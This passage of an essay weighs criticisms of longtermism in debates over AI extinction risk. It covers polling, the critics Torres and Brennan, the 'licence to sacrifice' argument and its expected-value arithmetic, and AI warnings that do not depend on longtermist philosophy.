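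Greenwood (2026) makes the point with satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagining a country that ignores its aviation engineers and spends its drone safety budget on new graduates and bloggers, who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate everyone. The joke is fair about who gets paid to think about AI policy, but as an argument it depends on a dangerous superintelligence being as unlikely as a dog with thumbs. The median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance of disaster at 5%.

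Josh Marshall is more cautious in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published in Talking Points Memo. He is troubled that so many people who predict doom, including Coxon, come from the overlapping communities of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. He considers the popular versions of these movements a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", but he warns readers not to conclude that AI must therefore be fine.

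The public doesn't seem to find the basic worry strange. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence in July 2023. Students at an elite university were less concerned, with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreeing in 2024.

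Someone can agree with that sentence without wanting to fill other galaxies with digital minds. The democratic objection is strongest against plans that hardly anyone outside the movement has heard of. MacAskill's proposed clause on travel beyond the solar system, for example, might eventually give the public more control, but its adoption would depend on the public not paying attention.

Häggström's demand for worldwide consent and Shulman and Thornley's limits on government spending show that several people in these debates share the objection. Longtermists can reply that elections leave out people who haven't been born yet. That is true, but longtermists have appointed themselves to represent the unborn, who can't choose their representatives.

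### A licence to sacrifice the living?

The philosopher Alice Crary has called longtermism a toxic ideology. Torres, whom Brennan quotes, asks "what exactly is off the table" if the end can justify the means and the end is paradise. Bostrom's calculation shows why they are worried. It values a tiny cut in the risk of extinction at a hundred million lives, so someone who cared only about total value would be willing to kill fifty million people to reduce the risk by that much.

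MacAskill and Ord both reject this. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that attempts to justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even to achieve the best outcome. Ord warns readers of *The Precipice* not to act unilaterally or without integrity, however much is at stake. Brennan says that many longtermists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument when it leads to a monstrous conclusion. Human reason is fallible, so a person who concludes that genocide would save the future is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

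Fallibility alone doesn't solve the problem, though. Suppose that only one in a million people who reach such a conclusion are right, and that when they are right, the killing lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected gain is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

which is still more than the fifty million dead. To block the calculation, a longtermist can argue that mistaken atrocities damage the far future too, as they probably would by causing wars and destroying trust. Otherwise they need a rule against killing that no number of future lives can outweigh. A rule that gives way when the stakes are high enough won't do, because 10¹⁶ lives would exceed almost any limit. Critics have found a real difficulty here for longtermists who accept the total view and put no ceiling on value. It doesn't affect those who reject either assumption.

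There is much less evidence that longtermists act on such reasoning. Brennan notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs, and that much of what Torres complains about is ordinary campaigning, such as raising money and talking to governments. The hardest case is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Torres points out that MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012 and became his moral adviser. Brennan answers that effective altruists condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do evil. Neither the fraud nor the condemnation shows whether the movement's ideas played a part.

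Torres also criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI, even if those countries have nuclear weapons. That policy would put living people at risk. But governments have made similar trade-offs since 1945, and Brennan wonders how anyone could enforce the moratorium on AI research that Torres supports without threatening force. The policy also doesn't depend on longtermism, because someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill all eight billion people alive could accept some risk of war to save them.

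Most of the sacrifice that critics describe is neglect rather than violence. Brennan replies that large funders in the movement spread their money between present and future people, because the best opportunities in any one area run out. Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change would also justify much stronger action than governments now take, perhaps even a temporary ban on aeroplanes. But on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the returns on AI safety would have to fall very far before bednets were the better buy. Strong longtermists who still pay for bednets are therefore probably relying on something besides that calculation, such as doubts about the numbers or the moral theory behind them.

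Brennan thinks the disagreement over priorities is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This goes too far, since two people who agree on every fact may still fund different things if only one of them holds the total view.

Brennan also argues that Torres would ask more of living people than longtermists do. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. For most of history only half of children reached 15, and 96% do now, largely thanks to technology and economic growth. Brennan acknowledges that Torres may have overstated their position.

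### Warnings that don't depend on longtermism

Many people who warn about AI don't rely on longtermism, so refuting it wouldn't show that AI is safe. Newport doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, but he wants companies to stop making agents that work for days without supervision and have hacking tools. Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, but he has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

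Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and MIRI would therefore ask governments for much the same thing over the next few decades, even though Torres fears what MIRI hopes humanity will build afterwards.
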